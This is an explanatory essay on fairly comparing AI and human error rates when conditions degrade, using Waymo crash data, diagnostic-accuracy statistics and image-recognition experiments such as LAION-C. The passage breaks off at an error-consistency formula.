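# Comparing AI and human error rates fairly when operating conditions degrade

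## What it means to beat human performance in poor conditions

Comparisons between AI and people usually give one error rate for each, such as the share of scans misread or the number of crashes per million miles. Each rate is an average over the conditions encountered in testing or use. Fog, darkness, blurred images and missing information all change how often errors occur, and they may affect machines and people differently. A claim that an AI outperforms people in poor conditions therefore needs evidence from those conditions, and that evidence can be hard to get.

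Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had 1.28 crashes per million miles between 2021 and 2024, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. These figures come from *Rise of the machines*, an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), and cover only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. Nobody outside the company can calculate the same rates for wet roads or darkness. Teoh and colleagues found that 26 of Waymo's 64 crashes (41%) happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human crashes. They did not know how many miles Waymo or the human drivers had driven in the dark, so they warned readers not to treat these percentages as relative risks.

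The fleet's crash rate in the dark depends on how many of its roughly 50 million miles it drove in the dark, and that number is missing. If it was 20 million, the fleet crashed about as often in the dark (1.30 per million miles) as in the light (1.27). If it was only 10 million, the rate in the dark was 2.6, nearly three times the rate in the light. The crash record is consistent with either mileage. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) gives some reason to favour the larger one, since it reports that the fleet drives proportionally four times as many overnight miles as the average person. But clock time is only a rough guide to light, and Waymo's downloadable mileage data is split by place, with no figures for light or weather. The problem is worse for wet roads, where the fleet had two crashes. A count of two is compatible with a true expected number anywhere from about 0.2 to 7, so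 even perfect mileage data would leave the rate very uncertain.

### Errors, thresholds and the ROC curve

An error rate can be the share of cases with an error or the number of errors per unit of exposure, which is the amount of activity during which an error could have happened. Crash statistics measure exposure in miles. The rate ratio is the AI's rate divided by the human rate. For the Waymo figures above, it is about 0.32.

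In medical testing, researchers can count individual cases, and the two kinds of error have very different consequences. A reader can miss a case by calling a sick patient healthy, or raise a false alarm by calling a healthy patient sick. Researchers check for both errors against a reference standard, the best available way to determine the right answer, such as a biopsy. The invented counts below describe one reader who judges 1,000 scans.

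| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Reader reports disease | 80 | 90 (false alarms) |
| Reader reports no disease | 20 (missed cases) | 810 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader catches, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader correctly clears, here 810 out of 900, or 90%. The overall error rate is 110 out of 1,000, or 11%. A machine that reported "no disease" on every scan would have a lower overall error rate, with only 100 errors, but it would miss every diseased case. This is why medical studies report sensitivity and specificity together. The textbook chapter *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* (Newman and Kohn, 2020) advises readers to be suspicious of any study that highlights only one of them, because any test can reach 100% on one if the other is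 allowed to fall to zero.

Most diagnostic AI systems give each case a score and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold that someone has chosen. The threshold sets the operating point, which is the balance between missed cases and false alarms. Lowering it catches more disease but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A person who answers only yes or no appears as a single point on the same graph. If that point lies below the AI's curve, the AI would have both higher sensitivity and a lower false-alarm rate at some threshold, though the hospital may not use that threshold.

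Poor conditions can change where a system operates on its ROC curve, or they can lower the curve itself. If blur reduces every score by the same amount, the ranking of cases and the curve stay the same, but a fixed threshold misses more disease. A developer could correct this by lowering the threshold for blurred images. If blur instead scrambles the scores of sick and healthy patients, the curve drops, and no choice of threshold can restore the lost performance. Radiologists may also shift their threshold, calling back more patients to be safe when they can see that an image is bad. This raises sensitivity and lowers specificity without any change in skill. A fall in sensitivity is therefore weak evidence about ability until we know how the false alarm rate changed.

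Driving has the same trade-off, but it is harder to see. An automated car can fail to brake for a pedestrian or brake hard for a shadow. Crash records include the first kind of failure fairly reliably, but they include needless braking only when it leads to a rear-end collision.

### Four kinds of poor conditions

The phrase "adverse conditions" runs together at least four things, and a result about one of them may tell us little about the others.

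When input is degraded, information is lost before the human or the AI makes a judgement. For example, a scan blurs when the patient moves, and fog scatters light so that a cyclist fades into the background. The human and the AI may not lose the same information. A car with radar and laser sensors receives different information than a driver's eyes do, while a radiologist and an algorithm may well look at the same file.

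Cases can be hard even when the input is good. Morgenstern (2018), in *Spectrum bias*, notes that a chest X-ray is very accurate at finding a large collapsed lung in a very sick patient but misses tiny ones in healthy patients. The image is equally sharp in both. On the road, a child who runs out from behind a parked van is a hard case even at noon in clear weather. Such events are rare, so finding enough of them to study takes a lot of driving data. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), a dataset of difficult driving scenes from Waymo vehicles, researchers searched about 6.4 million miles of driving logs. Automated filters kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers cut that to roughly 2,000, about 0.03% of the original.

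Worse working conditions affect people but usually not machines. For example, drivers may be tired, and doctors may have to decide without reference books or a patient's earlier scans. Newman and Kohn describe a contest that happens to isolate time pressure. Eleven pathologists examined 129 microscope slides for breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, and were asked to finish in about two hours, which is under a minute per slide. Their average area under the ROC curve was 0.810, and the best of them reached 0.884. Another pathologist, working without a time limit, spent 30 hours on the same slides and reached 0.966. This one person may have been unusually good, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of time pressure, but it is large and the slides were identical.

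The remaining kind of poor condition is a situation unlike the AI's training data, which may still be ordinary for people. The lymph-node contest did not test for this. Its organisers randomly split slides from two Dutch hospitals into a training set and a test set, so both sets came from the same places. A third hospital with another scanner or another way of staining tissue could have produced images that looked normal to a pathologist but differed from those used to train the software. The driving equivalent would be a first snowfall for a system trained only in snowless cities. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers provides no evidence about snow, because the cities it covers have no appreciable snowfall and neither side's record includes it.

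In practice the four often occur together. Waymo attributes the late-night surge in human fatal crashes to fatigue, darkness and impaired driving. Of these, darkness degrades the input, while the other two affect the driver's ability to respond to it. A driverless fleet could do better than people at three in the morning because its sensors cope well with the dark, or just because it doesn't get tired or drunk, so a better record at that hour doesn't by itself show that the fleet sees well in poor light.

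### Three questions that sound alike

Even when the condition is specified, the question "does the AI do better in fog?" could be about who makes fewer errors in fog, whose performance drops more from clear weather to fog, or who makes fewer errors over the whole mix of clear and foggy cases met in use. The invented figures below compare three AI systems with the same group of people, in a service where nine in ten cases are clear.

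| | Error rate, clear | Error rate, fog | Rise | Error rate, whole mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6% | 12% | 6 points | 6.6% |
| System A | 2% | 15% | 13 points | 3.3% |
| System B | 2% | 9% | 7 points | 2.7% |
| System C | 11% | 13% | 2 points | 11.2% |

System A makes half as many errors as people overall but more errors than people in fog. System B makes fewer errors than people both overall and in fog, although fog raises its error rate slightly more than theirs. Fog barely affects System C's error rate, so an engineer could truthfully call it robust, but people make fewer errors than it does in all conditions. A hospital deciding whether to send its bad scans to a machine or a radiologist needs the error rates of both on bad scans. The increase in error rate as conditions degrade is more useful to a developer looking for a weakness to fix.

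The size of a loss also depends on how one measures it. If an AI's error rate rises from 1% to 4%, it has quadrupled, but the increase is only three percentage points. If the human error rate rises from 8% to 14%, the increase is six points, but the rate has less than doubled. Both measures are valid, but researchers who choose one after seeing the results can nearly always make the side they prefer look more robust.

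*Do time of day and day of week matter*, a study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, compared the crash rates of people and Waymo's fleet by time of day and day of the week, using 127 million driverless miles. Human rates peaked between midnight and 4 a.m., at 2.00 to 4.82 times the overall human average on weekdays and 2.67 to 6.23 times on weekends. The fleet had lower rates of injury crashes and airbag crashes than people in every period examined. This does not show that the fleet's crash rate rose by a smaller factor at night than the human rate did, because a fleet with a very low daytime rate could have a larger relative increase and still crash less often than people.

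An overall comparison of crash rates requires choosing whose mix of driving conditions to use. Scanlon and colleagues calculated that people who drove in the same places and at the same hours as Waymo's fleet would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the human population at large. The fleet's rate of injury crashes was 82% lower than that adjusted human rate. The adjustment seems right for judging the service Waymo runs, but a fleet that took over ordinary commuting would meet a different mix of conditions and need a new comparison.

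### Which people, working how

A human comparator consists of particular people working in particular circumstances, and the lymph-node contest shows how much the choice of comparator can affect the verdict. The five best algorithms had an average area under the curve of 0.960, far above the average of 0.810 for the eleven hurried pathologists and slightly below the 0.966 of the one unhurried pathologist. The single best algorithm, at 0.994, scored higher than all of them. Newman and Kohn add that the two averages are not truly comparable, because the human average includes every pathologist in the group while the other includes only the top five of 32 algorithms. The fair human figure depends on what the algorithm would replace. The hurried group had two hours, which the organisers estimated to be a realistic clinical pace, so its score is the better guide to routine work. The unhurried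 pathologist's score is closer to the best a person can do with the slides.

Road safety research makes a similar distinction. Teoh and colleagues point out that the ordinary human crash rate includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers, so it measures how people actually drive much more than how well a person could drive. They regard both as legitimate research questions. For the more demanding question of how well a person could drive, Waymo uses a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are already on the developing conflict. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that researchers fitted the model's reaction times to real drivers who had their eyes on the road when a conflict began, and made response time depend on how quickly the surprising event unfolded. The model therefore responds faster to a car ahead that brakes hard than to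 one that drifts gradually out of its lane.

A model of an alert driver can be used in a simulation, but it has no crash record. Waymo notes that nobody can readily say how many miles people drive while this attentive, because no one is attentive all the time. Missing mileage data also rules out a crash rate for sober drivers alone. No public source gives both crashes and miles for taxi drivers, whose work may be the closest match to a robotaxi's.

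The choice of which human drivers to compare against probably matters most in poor conditions. Removing drunk and sleepy drivers from the human record would lower the crash rate at every hour, but the drop should be largest late at night, when the light is also worst. A driverless fleet could therefore beat the people who are on the road at 3 a.m. by a wide margin but beat sober, rested drivers at that hour by much less, or not at all. A city deciding whether to allow the service at night has good reason to compare it with the drivers it has now, while an investigator asking whether a careful person would have seen a pedestrian has to compare it with an alert driver.

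## Why an average result does not settle the question

An overall error rate depends on how often errors occur in each operating condition and on how common each condition is. If w is the share of cases that fall in a condition and e is the condition-specific error rate, then

overall error rate = (w₁ × e₁) + (w₂ × e₂) + …

with one term for each condition and shares that add up to 1. The error rates belong to the AI or the people under test. The shares make up the case mix, and they depend on the hospital, the roads or whoever assembled the test. The same AI can therefore have a good average in one place and a bad one in another, even if its error rate in each condition never changes.

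In a hypothetical example, an AI errs on 2% of clear cases and 20% of degraded ones, while people err on 5% and 12%. If one case in ten is degraded, the AI's overall error rate is (0.9 × 2%) + (0.1 × 20%) = 3.8%, and the human rate is 5.7%.

| Share of cases degraded | AI | People |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 5.7% |
| 27% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| 40% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 100% | 20.0% | 12.0% |

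The AI's error rate is 3 points lower than people's on clear cases and 8 points higher on degraded ones. Their overall error rates are equal when degraded cases make up 3/(3 + 8) of the total, or about 27%. Above that share, people make fewer errors overall. If the AI's error rate were only 1 point higher on degraded cases, the overall rates would not be equal until those cases made up 75% of the total. An AI that is slightly worse than people on degraded cases will therefore have a lower overall error rate on almost any realistic mix, so the overall rate is very little help in judging how it compares with people on degraded cases.

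The average is still the right figure for some decisions. In 1,000 scans, 100 of them degraded, the AI makes 18 errors on the clear scans and 20 on the degraded ones, while people make 45 and 12. A hospital that has to pick one reader for every scan, and regards all errors as equally bad, should pick the AI, which makes 38 errors to people's 57. But a hospital that can sort its scans by quality could reduce the total to 30 by giving the clear ones to the AI and the rest to people, and it could not work this out from the two averages alone.

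### Comparing both sides on the same mix

The comparison gets worse when the two averages come from places with different shares of degraded scans. Suppose the AI's 3.8% error rate comes from a hospital where 10% of scans are degraded, and the human rate of 7.8% comes from one where 40% are. The AI seems to lead by 4 points. But if only 10% of the scans people read had been degraded, their error rate would have been 5.7%, so more than half of the apparent lead comes from the difference between the hospitals.

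Standardisation removes this difference by applying both sides' condition-specific rates to one common mix. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015) traces the method back to at least the 18th century. It is usually applied to death rates, because a town with many old people will have more deaths than a young town even if it is just as healthy at every age. In direct standardisation, the analyst uses the study population's death rate at each age to calculate what its overall rate would be with a standard population's mix of ages. For the AI and the readers above, the standard could be the 10% mix, which gives error rates of 3.8% for the AI and 5.7% for the readers, or the 40% mix, which gives 9.2% and 7.8%.

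Indirect standardisation instead applies the standard population's rates to the study population's own mix. If people had read the AI's 1,000 scans at their usual error rates, they would have made 45 + 12 = 57 errors. The AI made 38, so its ratio of observed to expected errors is 0.67. This method needs only the AI's total error count, which makes it useful for a new system with few errors to split by condition. Scanlon and colleagues did much the same when they adjusted human crash rates to the places and hours of Waymo's driving. However, the AI's ratio is 0.4 on clear scans and 1.67 on degraded ones, a difference that the single ratio of 0.67 does not show. Indirect standardisation therefore makes an average fairer but does not show how the AI compares with people in poor conditions.

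Under either form of standardisation, the result is still an average, and when the ranking differs between conditions, the choice of standard mix determines whether the AI or humans have the lower error rate. It is safest to report the condition-specific rates first and then the average for the mix in which the AI will work. Direct standardisation also requires those condition-specific rates, and public crash records lack the mileage by condition needed to calculate them.

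Standardisation also equalises only the conditions that someone has recorded. If "degraded" covers everything from slight blur to a nearly useless image, and the AI received mostly slight blur, then giving that category the same weight for the AI and the humans leaves the comparison within it unfair. Finer categories help but leave fewer cases in each. Careless weighting can also introduce confounding, in which some other factor that affects the risk distorts the comparison. *A General formulation for standardization of rates* (2008) argues that the direct age standardisation applied each year to American cancer registry data can, and usually will, introduce confounding where there was none before.

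### Which side loses more

Whether an AI or a human copes better with degraded conditions can depend on whether the increase in errors is measured as a ratio or a difference. Suppose an AI's error rate rises from 1% on clear cases to 4% on degraded ones, while the human rate rises from 10% to 20%. The AI is more fragile by ratio (its error rate quadruples while the human rate doubles) but less fragile by difference (3 percentage points against 10), and it makes fewer errors than people in both conditions.

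The choice of scale is often implicit in the statistical model. Logistic regression, a standard tool for outcomes that are either right or wrong, works with odds, meaning errors divided by correct answers. The AI's odds of error rise from 1/99 to 4/96, a factor of about 4.1, and the human odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. An analyst who uses this model to test whether degradation affects the two sides differently will find that it affects the AI more, while another who fits a linear model to the same data will find, with equally correct calculations, that it affects people more.

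Ratios are also misleading for a system that is already very good in clear conditions. If engineers halved this AI's clear-condition error rate to 0.5% and left its degraded rate at 4%, the ratio would rise from 4 to 8. The AI would look twice as fragile even though its error rate had not risen in any condition. The difference between the two rates is useful for estimating how many extra errors a foggy month will bring, while the ratio is mostly useful for studying what causes the errors.

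### Why sensitivity and specificity move

Medicine often reports sensitivity and specificity, which only partly avoid the problem of case mix. Each uses only one group of patients, diseased or healthy, so adding more healthy patients of the same kind to a study changes neither. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* calls them "inherently stable measures of test performance" for practical purposes, but adds that study design and population can indirectly make them vary.

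That exception matters here because sensitivity is itself an average over different kinds of patients with the disease. Suppose a test catches 95% of advanced cancers and 60% of early ones. Its sensitivity is 88% at a specialist hospital where 80% of the cancers are advanced, but 67% in a screening programme where only 20% are. The test's detection rate for each kind of cancer is the same in both places. Specificity varies in the same way with the mix of patients who don't have the disease, who may be healthy or may have another condition that looks like it.

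This is the spectrum effect, which David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described in 1978 in a *New England Journal of Medicine* article on problems in evaluating diagnostic tests. They observed that a study with too narrow a range of diseased or healthy people could misrepresent how a test performs in practice. Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett give an example in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*. Researchers measured carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein in the blood, in 36 people with advanced cancer of the colon or rectum and found raised levels in 35. Healthy people had much lower levels, and doctors hoped to use the test for diagnosis or even screening. When later studies included patients with earlier cancers and patients with other bowel disorders, accuracy fell so far that doctors stopped using the test to find the disease and used it only to monitor patients already known to have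 it.

*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains the mechanism with a simulation. Each person has a true value of a trait, such as fasting blood glucose, and has the disease if that value is 7 or more. The test measures the trait with some error. A person whose true value is 7.1 can easily get a reading below 7, while a person at 12 almost never will. Overall accuracy therefore depends on how many people are close to the cut-off. The researchers then lowered the population's average value while keeping the cut-off at 7. The disease became rarer, and most people who still had it were only just above 7. Sensitivity fell and specificity rose, and each varied by about 30% over the range of the simulation.

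The test's accuracy depended more on how many people were near the cut-off than on how rare the disease was. In two simulated populations, 20% of people had the disease. In the first, many people were near the cut-off, and the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. In the second, the sick and the healthy formed two well-separated groups, and sensitivity rose to 98% and specificity to 99%. Usher-Smith and colleagues note that the second pattern can arise when researchers recruit patients from a hospital and healthy volunteers from the community, which is a common way to run a case-control study.

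The gap between two studies' accuracy figures can affect whether a doctor treats a patient. In one invented example, a doctor tests for bacterial infection in patients with colds and sore throats, about 10% of whom have one. A case-control study reports 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity for the test, so a patient who tests positive would have a 78% chance of infection. A study in the general population reports 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity, which would lower that chance to 50%.

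Real studies show the same inflation, though its size is uncertain. Researchers usually measure it with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a diseased patient tests positive divided by the odds that a healthy patient does. A reader with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a ratio of 36. In 1999, researchers who compared 218 test evaluations found that ratios were 3.0 times as high in studies with a separate control group as in studies of ordinary clinical patients (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). Inflation of that size would make the reader in this example appear to have roughly 87% sensitivity and 94% specificity.

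A similar 2006 comparison of 487 studies gave a factor of 4.9 for studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls. Only five studies had that design, and the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37, so this result adds little by itself. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* found consistent evidence that case-control designs and disease severity affect accuracy estimates, and that effects were generally stronger for sensitivity than for specificity. I trust the direction of the effect much more than any single estimate of its size.

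Spectrum bias is the mistake of applying an accuracy figure from one case mix to another. A difference in how common the disease is often signals a risk of this bias, but the direction of the bias is hard to predict. In *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, Newman and Kohn explain that pale skin is probably a more sensitive sign of iron deficiency in Tanzania than in the United States, because the deficiency is more common and more severe there. Sensitivity can also be lower where more disease is found. Where blood screening for prostate cancer is widespread, doctors find many more cancers, but a lot of these are too small to feel, so a physical examination misses a larger share. In a review of 23 meta-analyses that Usher-Smith and colleagues cite, about one in three showed a statistically significant link between how common the disease was and the test's sensitivity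 or specificity.

When an AI and people read the same cases, an unusual mix affects both, so the comparison may hold even if neither accuracy figure carries over to practice. Newman and Kohn make this point about the lymph-node contest. They write that the slides would have to be unrealistically hard for humans but easy for algorithms to overturn its result, and they doubt this because the pathologist who took 30 hours got almost all of them right. That shows a person could read the slides, but the set could still have included too many that take a long time to read, which would have hurt the hurried pathologists far more than the software.

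Degraded input adds to the problem by increasing measurement error. On a sharp scan, only borderline cases are at much risk of misclassification, but blur puts fairly clear cases at risk too. A very large tumour may still be obvious on a blurred scan. A study that tests blurred scans using only large tumours could therefore find almost no effect of blur on either the AI or the radiologists, but this result would not show how blur affects their error rates on small tumours, for which image quality matters.

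### How many degraded cases a comparison needs

A separate result for poor conditions requires enough cases from those conditions. Researchers usually choose a sample size that gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. For two independent groups with error rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of cases in each group is

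n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the two-sided 5% limit and 0.84 to the 80% power. For the 20% and 12% error rates on degraded cases, this gives about 326 readings per side. If researchers draw cases at random and one in ten is degraded, each side needs some 3,260 cases to yield that many.

The overall comparison needs fewer cases. Distinguishing error rates of 3.8% and 5.7% takes about 1,960 cases per side, of which only about 196 would be degraded. A team could plan its study properly and find that the AI does better overall, yet have slightly under a 60% chance of detecting that people do better on degraded cases. If the study missed this reversal, reporting "no significant difference" on degraded cases would be true but quite misleading. With 100 degraded cases per side and exactly the expected number of errors, 20 for the AI and 12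 for people, the 95% confidence interval for the AI's excess error rate would run from about −2 to 18 percentage points.

Pairing, in which the AI and people judge the same cases, reduces the number needed. The comparison then depends on how often one side errs and the other doesn't, so cases that both get wrong no longer add noise. Suppose both err on 8% of degraded cases, the AI alone errs on another 12%, and people alone err on another 4%. The error rates are still 20% and 12%, but about 190 shared cases are enough, whereas the independent design needed 326 for each side. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance when comparing two language models on the same questions, because the same ones tend to be hard even for unrelated models.

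The saving depends on that overlap. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) states that the paired standard error in Miller's formula is smaller when the two models' expected scores on the questions are positively correlated. An algorithm and a radiologist looking at the same blurred file may well struggle with the same cases, but a radar and a human eye in fog may not, in which case pairing would save less. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a sample-size calculator that uses a two-proportion formula and can simulate errors linked by shared difficulty.

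Oversampling saves even more when the degraded condition is rare. Researchers who can identify degraded cases in advance can collect 326 of them directly, or 190 for the paired design, without gathering thousands of clear ones. The raw average from such a sample doesn't reflect ordinary use. With half the cases degraded, the AI errs on 11% and people on 8.5%, and researchers have to weight the condition-specific rates by the real mix to get back to 3.8% and 5.7%. Medical reader studies often use enriched test sets for a similar reason. Researchers also need to label cases as degraded before looking at anyone's answers, because picking cases that the AI got wrong would bias the comparison against it.

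All of these numbers are calculated as if the cases were independent, but poor conditions tend to come in clusters. One foggy morning can supply hundreds of video clips, and one badly adjusted scanner can supply a week of blurred images. Suppose a team collects 330 foggy clips, ten from each of 33 drives, and errors within a drive have a correlation of 0.3. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 330 clips are equivalent to about 89 independent ones. Collecting ten more clips from the same mornings would help much less than collecting clips on ten more foggy mornings.

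Testing many conditions separately creates the opposite risk of finding differences that aren't there. With ten independent conditions and a 5% false-alarm chance in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. *evalci* corrects for every comparison made, including those a user might prefer not to report. For a claim about AI in poor conditions, naming the few conditions of interest before collecting data is better still.

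### When no errors have occurred

Serious errors may be so rare that a test in poor conditions contains none, even though the true error rate is above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. An AI with no errors in 100 foggy cases could still have an error rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. If people err on 1% of such cases, the AI would need to complete about 300 without an error to show that it is better.

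The rule also works for errors per mile. Suppose people have one serious crash per million miles in heavy rain. A driverless fleet would need to drive about 3 million miles in heavy rain without a serious crash to show that its rate is lower. If only 2% of its driving is in heavy rain, it would have to drive 150 million miles in total. A single serious crash in the rain raises the requirement from 3 million rainy miles to about 4.7 million. These figures treat the human rate as known exactly, but it is also uncertain, so the real requirement is higher.

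### Counting the cases the AI declines

Many AI systems can decline a case, and they are most likely to do so in poor conditions. Suppose an AI receives 1,000 degraded cases, declines 300 and gets 70 of the other 700 wrong. Its error rate on the cases it accepted is 10%. Comparing that with the 12% that people get on all 1,000 is unfair, because the 700 accepted cases were easier for people too.

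| | 700 accepted cases | 300 declined cases | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 50 errors (7.1%) | 70 errors (23.3%) | 120 errors (12%) |
| AI, with people taking declined cases | 70 errors (10%) | 70 errors (23.3%) | 140 errors (14%) |

On the cases that both judged, people made 20 fewer errors than the AI. The cases the AI declines go to people, who make the same 70 errors on them as before, so using the AI raises total errors from 120 to 140. The AI's 10% error rate is correct, but the fair comparison is with the human rate of 7.1% on the same cases.

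Diagnostic research has a close parallel in studies that leave out unclear test results. Newman and Kohn discuss bedside ultrasound for blood clots in the leg. Two studies with 146 patients in total found a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%, but may have excluded scans that were hard to interpret. A third study enrolled 183 consecutive patients and required a yes or no answer for every scan. It found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. Newman and Kohn think the exclusions could explain the difference, though the studies also differed in other ways. They recommend reporting unclear results as a separate category, with separate counts for patients with and without the disease.

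Declining cases can be a strength. If the AI above had made 35 errors on the 700 cases it accepted, the combined total would have been 105, fewer than people made alone. The combination does better than people alone if the AI makes fewer errors than people on the cases it keeps, which here means fewer than 50. This assumes that people do as well on the declined cases as they did before. They may do better if they have more time for each case, or worse if the cases arrive as sudden requests to take over a moving car.

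When an AI declines a case, sometimes nobody takes it over. A robotaxi company that suspends service in a storm has no crashes during the storm, but its customers may drive themselves, take a bus or stay at home, and each choice carries a different risk. In eye screening, a patient whose photograph the software cannot grade may need a second appointment and may not come to it. The AI's error count includes none of these outcomes, so a fair comparison requires tracking what happened in the declined cases.

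## Experiments that give people and machines the same degraded input

Crash records and hospital files rarely show how often people and machines each faced fog or a blurred scan. Researchers can control this in a laboratory. They degrade each item in one set of images or recordings at several strengths, then give people and models the same files and the same list of possible answers. They plot accuracy against the strength of the degradation, with one curve for people and one for models. At a given strength, the group with the higher curve makes fewer errors, and the group with the steeper curve loses accuracy faster as conditions get worse.

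Most of these experiments test object recognition. The viewer sees an image and chooses one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair, so a random guess is right 6.25% of the time. Every trial requires a choice and each category comes up equally often, so a viewer can't score better just by becoming more cautious. This removes much of the difficulty with operating points.

### From a human lead to a machine lead

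*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) tested people and three well-known image classifiers on twelve kinds of distortion, including blur, low contrast, rotation and random noise. The classifiers were neural networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Most of the experiments had five or six participants, and the experiments together came to 82,880 trials. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds before a noise pattern replaced it to interrupt further processing in the brain. The networks analysed each image in a single pass, and the researchers chose the short exposure to hold people to something similar.

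People and networks did about equally well when images lost their colour. People did slightly better at low contrast and much better with blur, rotation and uniform noise, which changes the brightness of every pixel by a random amount. As the noise increased, the networks' errors also became concentrated in a few categories. ResNet-152, for example, labelled almost every very noisy image a bottle. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) reanalysed these data and found that people had weak confusions across many pairs of categories, while networks had fewer but stronger ones. Errors concentrated in a few categories can matter more than the accuracy figure suggests, for example if a diagnostic system labels most blurred scans healthy.

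Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on distorted images. A network trained on one distortion beat people on it by a wide margin, but gained little or no protection against others. After training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, a network scored close to chance on uniform noise, although the two look much alike to people. Training on eight distortions at once didn't help with unfamiliar noise either. When the researchers left one kind of noise out of the training, accuracy on it stayed at 11% to 14%, while a network trained on that noise scored above 70%. People coped with many of these distortions despite having no experience of them, so it is possible to handle a new distortion without training on it.

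*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images. By then, the best models were more accurate than people on 12 of the sets. People were still more accurate on blurred images, sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, and images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The size of the training set made the biggest difference. Standard networks did far better after training on 14 million to 940 million images than on about one million.

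However, collections of that size come largely from the web, where blurred and noisy pictures are common. A model might score well only because its training data already contained the test distortions.

### LAION-C

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) addressed this doubt with six distortions that are unlikely to occur even in LAION, a huge public collection of web images. The mosaic distortion replaces each tile of a picture with another photograph of similar average colour. The glitched distortion shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates its colour channels, and the vertical lines distortion redraws it in short coloured strokes. Two others cover the picture, one with geometric shapes and the other with stickers, which are small patches of other photographs. The luminance checkerboard distortion brightens and darkens alternate squares. The researchers tuned each distortion's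 five strengths so that either people or a standard vision model fell to chance at the highest.

The human experiment had 19 students and 11,400 trials. The students saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They warmed up on different distortions to avoid practising on the ones in the test, and earned small bonuses for high accuracy. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five strengths. EVA-G is the model with the highest overall score.

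| Distortion | Average observer | Best observer | EVA-G | Best model for that distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 | 53.6 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 78.2 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 | 58.2 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 53.4 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 | 98.6 |
| Mean of all six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | |

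On the last three distortions, the best model beat the best observer by about 41, 18 and 35 percentage points. The first three were close to ties. Each observer judged about 300 images per distortion, so a single person's score has a margin of error of nearly plus or minus 6 points. The human lead on mosaic and the machine lead on vertical lines could therefore both be due to chance. At the highest strength of vertical lines, people did better than every model.

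The "best observer" column is hard to beat because it combines the top scorers from different groups. Each student worked on only two of the distortions, so about six people covered each one, and no single person achieved the 55.2% average. The last column has a similar advantage, since it picks the best of dozens of models after the results are known, while a hospital or carmaker would have to choose one system in advance. EVA-G leads the average observer by 20 points overall, but is 2 points behind on mosaic and level on glitched images.

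The overall means also depend on which distortions the researchers included. On the mosaic, glitched and vertical-lines distortions alone, EVA-G would average 57.7%, the best observers 64.0% and the average observer 55.1%. Six equally weighted artificial distortions don't represent the mix of cases in any real service.

The models' large lead on covered images probably comes partly from using the background. At the highest strength, stickers hide about 92% of the object and geometric shapes about 93%. Li and colleagues suggest that some models classify such images from the background still visible. A patch of water, for example, makes "boat" a good guess. But a driving system also has to notice pedestrians in places where they are rare, and relying on the background there would lead to the wrong answer.

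LAION-C shows that people are no longer generally better than machines at recognising objects in degraded still images when the list of categories is fixed, although they can still match or beat the best models on some distortions. The older belief that people are generally better was correct for the networks of 2018. The general-purpose models in the study, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2% overall. Both date from 2024, so current models would probably score higher.

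Similar accuracy doesn't mean that people and machines fail on the same images. Researchers measure the overlap with error consistency,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

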